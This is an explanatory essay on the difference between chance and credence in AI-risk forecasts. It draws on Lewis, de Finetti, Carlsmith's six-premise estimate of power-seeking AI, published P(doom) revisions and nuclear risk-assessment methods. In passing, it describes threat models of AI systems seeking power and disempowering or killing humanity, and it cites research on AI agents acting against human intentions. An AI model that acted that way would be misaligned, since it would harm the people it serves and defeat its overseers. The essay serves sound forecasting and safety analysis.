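# Chance and credence in forecasts of AI risk

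## Chance, credence and what a risk percentage can mean

A risk percentage expresses how likely a bad outcome is, and it can stand for either a chance or a credence. A chance is how strongly some process in the world tends to produce the outcome, whatever anyone thinks. A credence is how strongly a person believes that the outcome will occur. Everyday English uses "a 10% chance" for both, and so does most public discussion of the risks from artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems to human intentions, wrote about the possibility that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* presented this as a personal view and not a company figure. The L.A. Times' headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026),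 taken literally, is a question about chance, although Hubinger had reported a credence.

### Two coins

Suppose a person has two coins. The person knows that the first is fair and that the second has the same face on both sides, but does not know whether that face is heads or tails and has no reason to favour either. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, and at even odds neither is a better bet.

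If each coin is tossed once and both land heads, the person has learned nothing about the fair coin. The right figure for heads on its next toss is still 50%, and inspecting the coin would not change that. The same-faced coin must have two heads, so it will land heads every time. The person could have found this out without a toss by turning the coin over.

Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, explains objective probability to machine-learning researchers using a coin with the same face on both sides. Over endless tosses, its share of heads goes to 1 or 0, depending on which face it has and not on anyone's beliefs. So someone who gives this coin a 50% chance of heads is describing their own uncertainty about which face it has, while the 50% for a fair coin describes the coin itself.

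The chance of an event is the objective probability that a process or set-up produces it, whatever anyone believes. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), points out that "the coin is fair" is shorthand, since the coin, the tosser, the landing surface and the air together make the chance of heads 50%. Radioactive decay is a simpler example. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and it would have that chance even if no other radium existed. Chance therefore differs from frequency, though frequencies are good evidence about chances. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly seven heads about 12% of the time, even though the chance of heads is 50% on every toss.

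A credence is a person's degree of belief that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bets are one way to give the number a meaning. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim should be willing to risk up to four dollars to win one. People can have credences in almost anything, including claims that have no chance of being true. Kim's example is the evil demon that Descartes imagined. A person may have a small credence that it exists even if no such demon is possible in the real world.

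Credences need not be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes physical probability and personal confidence from a third concept, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. If one forecaster has a credence of 1% in AI catastrophe and another has 60%, it makes sense to ask which figure the evidence supports better.

### Events and propositions

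The same event can have both a chance and a credence, so it is a mistake to assign chances only to events and credences only to propositions. An event is something that may or may not happen in a given set-up and period, such as a machine failing within a month. "The machine will fail this month" is a proposition, and people can believe it to any degree. Lewis defines the chance of an event as the chance that the matching proposition is true. The machine may have a 2% chance of failing this month while one engineer has a credence of 5% that it will and a colleague has a credence of 0.1%.

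The time period is part of the event being forecast, and a summary can easily change it. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article applies the 10% to "this decade", though Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". In September 2026 the 2020s had little more than three years left, so the two phrases describe different events, and a person may well have different credences in them.

Chance and credence differ most clearly when the facts are already settled. Given a sharp enough definition of hostile goals, a trained model either has them or lacks them, so the chance that it has them is now 1 or 0. As Lewis puts it, "What's past is no longer chancy." A researcher who cannot tell whether the model has hostile goals may still reasonably have a credence of 5%, or of 50%, that it does. Similarly, a coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, but everyone in the room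 still has a credence of 50% in heads.

Lewis illustrates how chances change over time with a walk through a labyrinth. A walker enters at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start, drop to 26% by 11:30 after some unlucky turns, and climb to 78% by 11:45. At 11:49 the walker arrives, and from then on the chance is 100%. A friend who waits outside and hears nothing could sensibly keep a credence of 42% the whole time.

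Before an AI model is trained, there may be some chance that training will give it hostile goals. After training, the model either has hostile goals or doesn't, but the developer may not know which. Someone who then says there is "a 5% chance the model is hostile" is using the word "chance" to state a credence, which is their degree of confidence that the model is hostile.

Some future events are not chancy either. The chance that the next toss of the same-faced coin lands heads is already 0 or 1, because both faces are heads or both are tails.

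### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers and statisticians make a related distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the right model of a process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model or which facts are right, and more knowledge can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle what the word means.

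Real cases usually involve both chance and incomplete knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes someone who has flipped a new coin only a handful of times. Their doubt about the coin's bias is epistemic, and a thousand flips would remove most of it, but the next flip would be as random as before. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the analyst's choice of model, since a richer model can explain some of what a simpler one treats as noise.

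A single credence can reflect both kinds of uncertainty. The person's 50% reflects only aleatory uncertainty for the fair coin and only epistemic uncertainty for the same-faced coin.

### The Principal Principle

What should a person believe who does know the chance? Lewis's answer, which he named the Principal Principle, is that if someone knows the chance of an event to be x, and has no better information about whether it occurs, that person's credence in the event should also be x. In symbols:

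P(E | Ch(E) = x and K) = x

Here P is the credence of a reasonable person, E is the proposition that the event occurs, Ch(E) is its chance, and K is whatever else the person knows. The vertical bar means "given that".

The phrase "no better information" does a good deal of work, and Lewis explains it with a short questionnaire. Someone is sure that the coin for a noon toss is fair, so the credence in heads should be 50%. Now add evidence that seems to favour heads: the coin's weight is off centre, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. If the person somehow remains sure that the chance is 50%, the credence should remain 50% as well. All of this evidence bears on the toss only by way of the chance, and the person has already made up their mind about the chance. (A sensible person would no longer be sure. Lewis concedes that this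 may be so, and replies that one can still ask what an unreasonably stubborn person ought to believe about the toss.)

Suppose it is now afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin fell heads. The credence should now be close to 100%, although the chance just before noon was 50%. The witness's report is better information because it bears directly on the outcome. Lewis calls the permitted kind of evidence "admissible". He doesn't define the term, but as a rule he counts as admissible everything that has happened up to the time of the toss, and any theory of how chances depend on what has happened.

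The questionnaire also illustrates resilience, which is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence. A credence based on a known chance is resilient because only evidence about the outcome itself should change it. The 50% credence for the same-faced coin has almost no resilience, since a single toss would move it to 0% or 100%.

Kim observes that under the principle, a known chance constrains credence, but not the other way around. If every AI researcher had a credence of 10% in catastrophe, it would not follow that catastrophe had a 10% chance. A chance also does not constrain the credence of someone who doesn't know it. Lewis calls it absurd to suppose that a coin's fairness alone fixes a person's credence at 50%, whether or not the person thinks the coin is fair.

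Lewis and others later amended the principle because it leads to a contradiction in theories where the whole course of events, including the future, determines present chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, even philosophers who propose amendments accept the original as an extremely good approximation. The difference is too small to matter for a single toss or most other local events.

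### Credence when the chance is unknown

With AI, nobody is in the comfortable position of knowing the chance. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", and also that 10% within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks together. They can sound contradictory, but they are consistent if the 10% is a credence. A person who does not know the chance can spread belief over several models, each of which gives the event a definite chance, and take the average:

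P(E) = Σ P(Mᵢ) × Ch(E under Mᵢ)

The sum runs over all the models M₁, M₂ and so on, where a "model" is a description of a process, such as "this coin is fair", not an AI model. The models must exclude one another and cover every possibility the person takes seriously, so that the credences in them add up to 1. The result is the person's overall credence in the event, an average of the chances the models give it, weighted by the credence in each model. The formula follows from the Principal Principle and the ordinary rules of probability, because a person who supposes that a model is true should have a credence in the event equal to the chance the model gives it.

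Lewis's last question supplies a worked case. Someone believes to degree 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. The overall credence in heads is

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

This person should believe in heads to degree 62% while being certain that the chance of heads is not 62%.

The same sum gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for the same-faced coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the point with a coin that might have any bias. If θ is the coin's chance of heads, and the person spreads belief evenly over every value of θ from 0 to 1 (a uniform prior), the average is again 0.5. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called ignorance of the chances and knowledge that they are equal "two quite different states of knowledge". Both states give the same average, and the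 difference shows only when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in a row. A coin with bias θ does this with chance θ³, so the person should multiply the credence in each value of θ by θ³ and rescale the results to add up to 1. The chance of three heads is 0.729 for a bias of 0.9 and 0.001 for a bias of 0.1, so the higher bias is now 729 times as credible as the lower. The rescaled credences follow the curve 4θ³, and the average of θ under that curve is 4/5, so the overall credence in a fourth head is 80%. Laplace found that, in general, the credence in another head after N heads in N tosses is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

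| Heads so far, no tails | Fair coin | Same-faced coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 80% |

Those three tosses changed the person's beliefs but not the coin's chance of heads. If that chance was 60% at the start, it is still 60%. An overall credence of 80% also does not mean the person is confident that the chance is near 80%. Under the curve 4θ³, the credence that the true chance lies within five percentage points of 80% is only about 21%, and the credence that the coin favours tails is about 6%.

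The 80% also depends on the uniform prior. Someone who knows that nearly all coins are close to fair would barely change their estimate after seeing three heads. Spreading belief evenly is also less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on which quantity the belief is spread over. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that the next cube has a side of less than half a foot is 1/2 if belief is spread evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if it is spread over face areas, and 1/8 if it is spread over volumes.

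Many combinations of credences and chances produce a figure of 10% for AI catastrophe under the formula. One forecaster may be sure of a single model on which the chance is 10%, and then has nothing more to learn about which model is right. Another may have a credence of 10% in a model that makes catastrophe certain and 90% in a model that makes it impossible, and would move to 100% or 0% on finding out which is true. A third may be split evenly between models with chances of 2% and 18%, and would move only to 2% or 18%. Hubinger's one-line estimate could have come from beliefs of any of these kinds.

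People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a forecaster should report. Some think one overall credence is enough because, as *It's all in your head* (2026) maintains, a personal probability can describe uncertainty from both ignorance and randomness. Others want a two-level estimate that separately gives the chance under each model and the credence in each model. A third group objects to putting any single probability on AI risk and would give a range of probabilities or no figure.

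## The view that one credence is enough

Most people who defend a single figure for AI risk are subjective Bayesians. They hold that a probability is a degree of belief, that the rules of probability keep a person's beliefs consistent, and that Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising those beliefs given new evidence.

### Beliefs as bets

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by what its holder is prepared to do. Going to the station is a bet that the train will run, and someone who doubted it enough would stay at home. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith similarly points out that people who try to influence the long-term future are betting on how it will go, whether or not they write down a forecast.

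Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, defined credence in terms of the prices at which a person would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $10, that person's credence in the event is 10%.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 10% that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 and a credence of 95% that it won't. A bookmaker offers a ticket on each outcome that pays $100 if that outcome happens. The forecaster values the tickets at $10 and $95, and so pays $105 for both. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster loses $5 whether or not there is a catastrophe. If the two credences had added up to 95%, the bookmaker would have made $5 by buying both tickets from the forecaster for $95.

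A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a bookmaker can make one against anyone whose prices break the rules of probability, and later mathematicians proved that nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey them. The result extends to bets that the bookmaker cancels and refunds unless some condition is met. The price a person sets for such a bet measures their credence *given* the condition. To avoid a Dutch book, their credence in "A and B" must equal their credence in A times their credence in B given A.

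Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out if humans go extinct, and Ramsey thought money bets an inexact measure of belief, since people differ in how much they value an extra dollar and in how much they like gambling. The argument still holds because the bookmaker only serves to expose an inconsistency. The forecaster above values a pair of tickets at $105 when the pair is worth $100, which would be a mistake even if no bookmaker existed. But the argument can detect only inconsistency, so a forecaster with credences of 1% and 99% passes the test, and so does one with 60% and 40%.

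### Probability as a state of knowledge

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that a probability describes what someone knows about a system. He used the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking one's own uncertainty about a thing for a property of that thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, defends the same position in *Probability is in the Mind* with the example of a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. He says the probability of heads is 0.5. A frequentist, who takes probabilities to be long-run frequencies, rejects that answer because a biased coin would not land heads half the time.

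The frequentist is talking about the coin's chance and Yudkowsky about a credence, so their dispute is over whether a number that isn't a frequency should be called a probability. The dispute matters for AI because there is no long series of AI catastrophes to count. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can sensibly give probabilities for events that don't repeat, such as a landing on Mars before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI this century.

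De Finetti went further than most and denied that chances exist. He could still explain why people talk about a coin's unknown bias. Suppose someone thinks that the order of heads and tails in an endless series of tosses carries no information, so that two heads followed by a tail is as credible as a tail followed by two heads. De Finetti proved that this person's credences will be the same as if they had averaged over an unknown chance of heads. The "unknown chance" can then be treated as a convenient way of organising beliefs that doesn't correspond to anything in the coin. Someone can agree that one credence is enough without denying that chances exist. Lewis believed in chances, but under his Principal Principle they are still converted into credences before anyone acts on them.

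A single credence can also take account of claims that are not about events. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers whether any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover an objective morality and be compelled to act on it. The answer to this philosophical question is already yes or no. Häggström is sceptical but not certain, so he thinks the possibility should get a probability between 0 and 1 and should lower the estimate of AI risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person has a credence of 20% that every superintelligent AI would be moral in this way, and that the risk of catastrophe is zero if so and 12.5% if not. The overall credence in catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%. (Zero may be too low, since Häggström notes that an objective morality might favour replacing humans with beings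 that feel more pleasure.) He admits some doubt about whether ordinary probability theory handles philosophical claims properly. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe within a hundred years at close to 10%, and he called this a "subjective Bayesian probability".

### Why one fixed choice needs only the overall credence

The strongest argument for a single number comes from decisions. Suppose an operator has to run a machine once, today, with no time to inspect it. A failure would cost $500 million, but for $30 million the operator can first fit a safeguard that is certain to prevent it.

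Consider two machines for which the operator's credence in failure is 10%. Machine A contains a part that breaks at random on 10% of runs. Machine B has a new design, which the operator is 90% confident is sound. If the design is sound the machine cannot fail, and if it is unsound the machine is bound to fail. The expected losses without the safeguard are

Machine A: 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million

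Machine B: 0.10 × 1 × $500 million + 0.90 × 0 × $500 million = $50 million

The safeguard costs less than $50 million, so the operator should fit it to either machine. It is worth buying for both if the overall credence in failure is above 6%, which is $30 million divided by $500 million.

This holds for any mixture of models. Let an option cost L if the event E happens and N if it doesn't. Averaging over the models M₁, M₂ and so on gives

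Expected loss = Σ P(Mᵢ) × [Ch(E under Mᵢ) × L + (1 − Ch(E under Mᵢ)) × N]

Since the credences P(Mᵢ) add up to 1, this simplifies to

Expected loss = N + (L − N) × Σ P(Mᵢ) × Ch(E under Mᵢ) = N + (L − N) × P(E)

Only the weighted average of the separate chances, the overall credence P(E), remains. Two people with the same P(E) and the same L and N for each option should therefore make the same choice, however they arrived at P(E).

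The proof assumes that the loss depends on whether the event happens, not on which model is true. It also assumes that the person wants to minimise expected loss, but someone who dislikes unknown odds for their own sake may not want to. If the options affect the risk, the person needs one credence for each option. Suppose the operator could instead pay $20 million for a backup of the same design that takes over if the machine fails. With a backup, machine A fails only if two parts break independently, so the credence in failure drops to 1%. The expected loss is then $20 million + 0.01 × $500 million = $25 million, which is less than with the safeguard. Machine B's backup would share any flaw in the design, so the credence stays at 10% and the expected loss is $70 million. The operator still needs only one credence per option, but could not have worked out the credences for the backup from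 the original 10% alone.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to build such a number for AI is Carlsmith's report, written in April 2021 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help those plans. Carlsmith breaks the route to disaster by 2070 into six premises and gives a credence for each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last premise refers to an existential catastrophe, which is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

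| Premise, by 2070 | Credence in 2021 | Product so far | Mainly a claim about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | an event |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | a fact: how useful planning and strategic awareness are |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | a fact: how hard alignment is |
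| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | an event |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | an event |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | a judgement of value |

Carlsmith did not sort the premises this way, and several belong partly in both groups. Whether anyone builds the systems by 2070 depends on future funding and politics, but also on how much computation the task requires, which is already a fact. The difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developents intend) will depend partly on what researchers discover in the meantime, and Carlsmith notes that fifty years is a long time to make progress. Still, the fourth and fifth premises describe possible future events, while Carlsmith's doubts about the second are mostly about whether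 the work people want done requires planning and strategic awareness. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises combines all these uncertainties into one credence of about 5%.

Carlsmith's credences can be multiplied however closely his premises are connected, because each is conditional on the premises before it. His 65% for the fourth premise, for example, is his credence in large-scale power-seeking *given* that people can build the systems, have strong incentives to do so and find alignment hard. People often object that credences can't be multiplied unless the premises are independent, and the podcaster Liron Shapira raises this worry about a similar list of his own in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. The objection would be fair if the credences were unconditional.

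Leaving out the conditions would greatly change the result. If power-seeking on that scale could happen only when the first three premises were true, the unconditional credence in it would be 13.5%, not 65%. Someone who put 13.5% into the fourth row would count the first three premises twice and get a final figure of about 1% instead of 5%.

The arithmetic is sound, but people may still be bad at estimating the probabilities that go into it. Carlsmith warns that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe after learning that the earlier premises were true. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high credence, so adding premises tends to push the product down. As a check, he redid the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. His figure also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and he would add a percentage point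 or two for those. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He published the numbers anyway because he thought the phrase "significant risk" would be less informative and harder to disagree with.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give a reason, but in a later essay he says he realised soon after publication that 5% was too low. The figure conflicted with his other beliefs. He had given a 65% probability to the systems being built, so an overall risk of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they were (5% divided by 65%). He writes that when he pictured himself facing machines that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that.

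### How a credence can move without the chance moving

Carlsmith's essay includes an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a person in a boat has a credence of 80% that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. The person thinks that a waterfall there would have a 10% probability of being big enough to kill, so the credence in dying is 8%. If the river has no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile down. When the boat passes that point and there is no sign, the credence in dying rises to 10%, although the river has not changed.

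Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, gave a longer example in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, posted on 12 June 2025 (Robins, 2025). P(doom) is the common name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though people define "doom" differently. Robins worked through a list by Shapira of reasons to think AI won't cause disaster, gave each reason a probability, and arrived at 30.63%. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) thought the risk very low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. The result was 2.76%.

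By 23 June Robins had changed the figure to 3.38%. He had read a paper from Anthropic on AI agents acting against human intentions, and his credence that advanced AI would be aligned without special effort had fallen from 40% to 15%. When he debated the estimate with Shapira on a podcast soon afterwards, he raised it from 3% to 8% within about an hour. Shapira argued, among other things, that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because people would have survived until now even if extinction were two years away. Robins agreed and reduced his discounts. The chance of an AI catastrophe is unlikely to have more than doubled during that conversation.

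The large revision came on 6 August 2026. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, starts from 42.22% before any discount, up from about 37.5% in the corrected version of the first post. Over the year he had become more confident that human-level AI was near and less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, though also more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous system in time. He now dropped two of his three discounts as mistakes. In place of the third he took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% on his own figure:

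0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With the old discounts, 42.22% would have become 3.8%. Changes in Robins's beliefs about AI that year therefore account for less than half a percentage point of the increase from 3.38%, and nearly all the rest comes from the new method, as he says. The chance of catastrophe may well have changed during that year, but Robins's decision to stop multiplying by 0.09 didn't change it. The two headline figures also describe slightly different events. The 2.76% is for doom by 2040, while the superforecasters' 0.88% is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

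Such revisions need not embarrass a subjective Bayesian, since credences are supposed to change. But a consistent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is, so nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x probability that evidence will multiply their credence by x. When Robins's credence was 2.76%, Robins should have given at most a 16% probability to new evidence ever raising it to 17.42%. Carlsmith advises simply saying "oops" when correcting a mistake in method, which this limit does not cover.

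Carlsmith also describes how ignoring the limit leads to a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 80% that a coming AI model will be frighteningly capable. The forecaster says today that doom would be 20% likely in that case, but would actually jump to 50% on seeing such a model. Today the forecaster agrees that, if the model is frighteningly capable, they will sell a ticket that pays $100 on doom for $30. After seeing such a model, the forecaster values the ticket at $50 and buys it back at that price, losing $20. A second bet, also made today, makes a loss certain. The bookmaker sells the forecaster, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if the model is frighteningly capable, a fair price at 80%. The forecaster now loses $18 if the model is frighteningly capable and $8 if it isn't.

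Someone who expects their credence to change should not always adopt the later credence now. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is in the air, and has good reason to ignore this. Carlsmith trusts his future self more on AI because he will have seen more of it by then.

### Repeated choices and chances to learn

The two 10% figures would no longer justify the same decision if the operator had to run the machines many times or could inspect them first. Machine A's chance of having failed at least once grows with each run, while machine B keeps working if its design is sound. An inspection could show whether machine B's design is sound, but not when machine A's part will break.

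A subjective Bayesian can reply that the operator also has a credence that machine A will fail at least once in ten runs, and another that an inspection of machine B would find a flaw, so each new decision still needs only one credence for each option. This is correct and a good defence of having one consistent set of beliefs. It doesn't justify publishing only one number from the set, because a reader who is told "10%" can't work out the others.

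Carlsmith published all six of his credences and invited anyone with a different forecast for the first premise to substitute their own. Bates goes further in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, preferring to show a whole distribution of possible risk levels on the grounds that an average can mislead. Developers release one AI model after another and can test each before release, so few of their decisions are like having to run a machine once, today, without looking inside.

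## The view that chance and credence should be stated separately

A two-level estimate states the chance under each model and the credence in each model. It would let a reader tell machine A from machine B, which a bare 10% does not. For machine A, the operator would report one model with a 10% chance of failure. For machine B, the operator would report 90% credence that failure is impossible and 10% credence that it is certain.

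Engineers developed this kind of estimate for nuclear power plants, where serious accidents are too rare for anyone simply to count them.

### Probability of frequency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study included curves showing how often accidents would kill a given number of people. Three years later a review committee criticised the study, mainly over the uncertainty of those curves. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) observes that an analyst who presents a risk curve is always asked, "How confident are you in the curve?" If the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence about accidents, the question is how confident the analyst is in that confidence, and it is unclear what an answer would mean.

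Kaplan and Garrick thought that frequentists and subjectivists were both right but were using one word for two ideas. Kaplan and Garrick kept "probability" for a degree of belief and used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones. The frequency of an accident at a plant is the number per year that would occur if the plant ran for millions of years. This frequency is a fact about the plant and serves as the chance. Nobody has run the plant for that long, so engineers can only have credences about the frequency. Kaplan and Garrick called this format "probability of frequency", and it lets engineers answer the awkward question plainly, for example by saying "I am 90% confident that the frequency is below one in 10,000 per year."

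They illustrate the format with two questions about a coin. Someone who asks for the probability of heads on the next toss wants a single number. Someone who asks what share of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads wants a curve showing how credible each share is. For a fair coin, nearly all the credence lies between 49% and 51%. For the same-faced coin, half of it lies at 0% and half at 100%. If φ is the frequency and p(φ) is the credence given to each value of it, the answer to the single-toss question is the average of the curve:

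P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

This is the formula for overall credence again, with an integral instead of a sum because φ can take any value between 0 and 1. The basic reason to publish both levels is that readers can calculate the average from the curve, but can't recover the curve if they are given only the average.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) says that a frequency alone suits a situation that repeats, and a probability alone suits a single attempt, such as a mission to Mars. Probability of frequency suits any situation that repeats or that someone can imagine repeating, and Kaplan considered it the most general and useful format. Because the repetition can be imagined, people can apply this format to a catastrophe that could happen only once.

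### A reactor example

Nuclear engineers call their method probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes it with the three questions that Kaplan and Garrick used to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, analysts typically present the results as a mean and several percentiles.

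In an example with invented figures, engineers want to know how often a new reactor design would suffer core damage. They consider four possible frequencies, measured per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

| Core damage per million reactor-years | Credence | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 21% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 40 |

The mean is the sum of the last column, about 66 per million reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 15,000 per reactor-year. For an event this rare, that is also the engineers' overall credence that a given reactor will suffer core damage in a given year. The median is 10 per million, since the engineers are 75% confident that the frequency is no higher than that. The 95th percentile is 100 per million, since they are 96% confident that it is no higher than that. The mean is more than six times the median because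 60% of it comes from the bottom row, which has a credence of 4%.

Suppose that fifty reactors of this design run for twenty years without core damage, which makes 1,000 reactor-years. The chance of this record would be about 37% if the frequency were 1,000 per million, 90% if it were 100 per million, and 99% or more at the two lower frequencies. Multiplying each credence by the matching chance and rescaling cuts the credence in the bottom row from 4% to 1.5%, and the mean drops from 66 to 41 per million. The median and the 95th percentile do not change. If the engineers had been certain from the start that the frequency was 66 per million, the same record would not have changed their estimate.

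Kaplan and Garrick use the same method for accidents that nobody has thought of. They put these in a separate category and treat the fact that none has happened yet as evidence about the category's frequency. They also maintain, following Jaynes, that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curve. This is harder to accept, because the 4% in the bottom row is a judgement. Colleagues who moved half of it to the row above would start with a mean of 48 instead of 66.

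Separating chance from credence can also correct the overall probability. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength varies between structures with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load varies with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the chance of failure is 0.27%. But engineers estimate those means from limited data. Suppose they think the mean strength is equally likely to be 45 or 55. The chance of failure is then either 1.0% or 0.06%, and the overall credence in failure is 0.54%. An engineer who used the best guess of 50 would report half that. Li and colleagues find that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, despite decades of theory about how to separate them.

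Stating the two separately also helps people decide what to do next. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Officials who don't know how often this happens can test the detector, while those who already know need a more reliable one. Research may also make officials less certain by uncovering sources of error nobody had considered.

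### Harriet's three models

The blogger titotal (2024) applied the same method to P(doom) in *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, an unfinished forum post from March. titotal imagines a woman called Harriet who can't decide between three models of AI. The cosmologist in the title is from a different example.

In the doom model, AI systems rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability and kill everyone, whatever people do. In the cautious model, this runaway improvement doesn't happen. Malicious people may get hold of powerful AI, but smaller disasters will probably frighten governments into imposing safeguards first. In the sceptical model, AI is going through another bout of hype and true general intelligence is a century away.

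| Model | Harriet's credence | Chance of doom | Contribution to overall credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 5% | nearly 100% | 5 percentage points |
| Cautious | 70% | 1% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Sceptical | 25% | 1 in a trillion | almost nothing |

Harriet's overall credence in doom is 5.7%, and about 88% of it comes from a model that she thinks is probably false. Safeguards make no difference in that model, so if they halved the risk in the cautious model, her overall credence would fall only to 5.35%. A reader who saw only the 5.7% might wrongly suppose that she expects better safeguards to reduce the risk a good deal.

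The table also shows how Harriet should respond to news. titotal suggests dividing the cautious model into three equally credible versions, in which the world's safeguards against biological and nuclear weapons are weak, moderate or strong. If the chance of doom is 2% with weak safeguards, 0.8% with moderate ones and 0.2% with strong ones, the average is still 1%. Harriet then reads about serious lapses at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and her credences in the three versions change to 60%, 30% and 10%. This raises the cautious model's average chance of doom from 1% to 1.46%. Such lapses would be about as likely in the doom and sceptical models as in the cautious one, so her credences in the three main models should not change. Her overall credence in doom rises from 5.7% to 6.0%.

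Evidence that AI systems can rapidly improve themselves would have a much larger effect. Suppose Harriet sees a result that is four times as likely under the doom model as under either of the others. Her credence in the doom model should rise from 5% to 17.4%, and her overall credence from 5.7% to 18%.

Progress since March 2024 has made the sceptical model hard to defend. If Harriet dropped it and rescaled her other two credences, her overall credence would be 7.6%, although neither remaining model would imply a higher risk than before.

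### Where the line between chance and ignorance falls

The 1% in Harriet's table began as the chance of doom in the cautious model. Once she divided that model by the strength of safeguards, the 1% became an average over facts she didn't know. She could divide the model further, since the state of each laboratory's locks and alarms is another such fact. With each division, more of what looked like chance turns out to be ignorance, while her overall credence stays at 5.7%.

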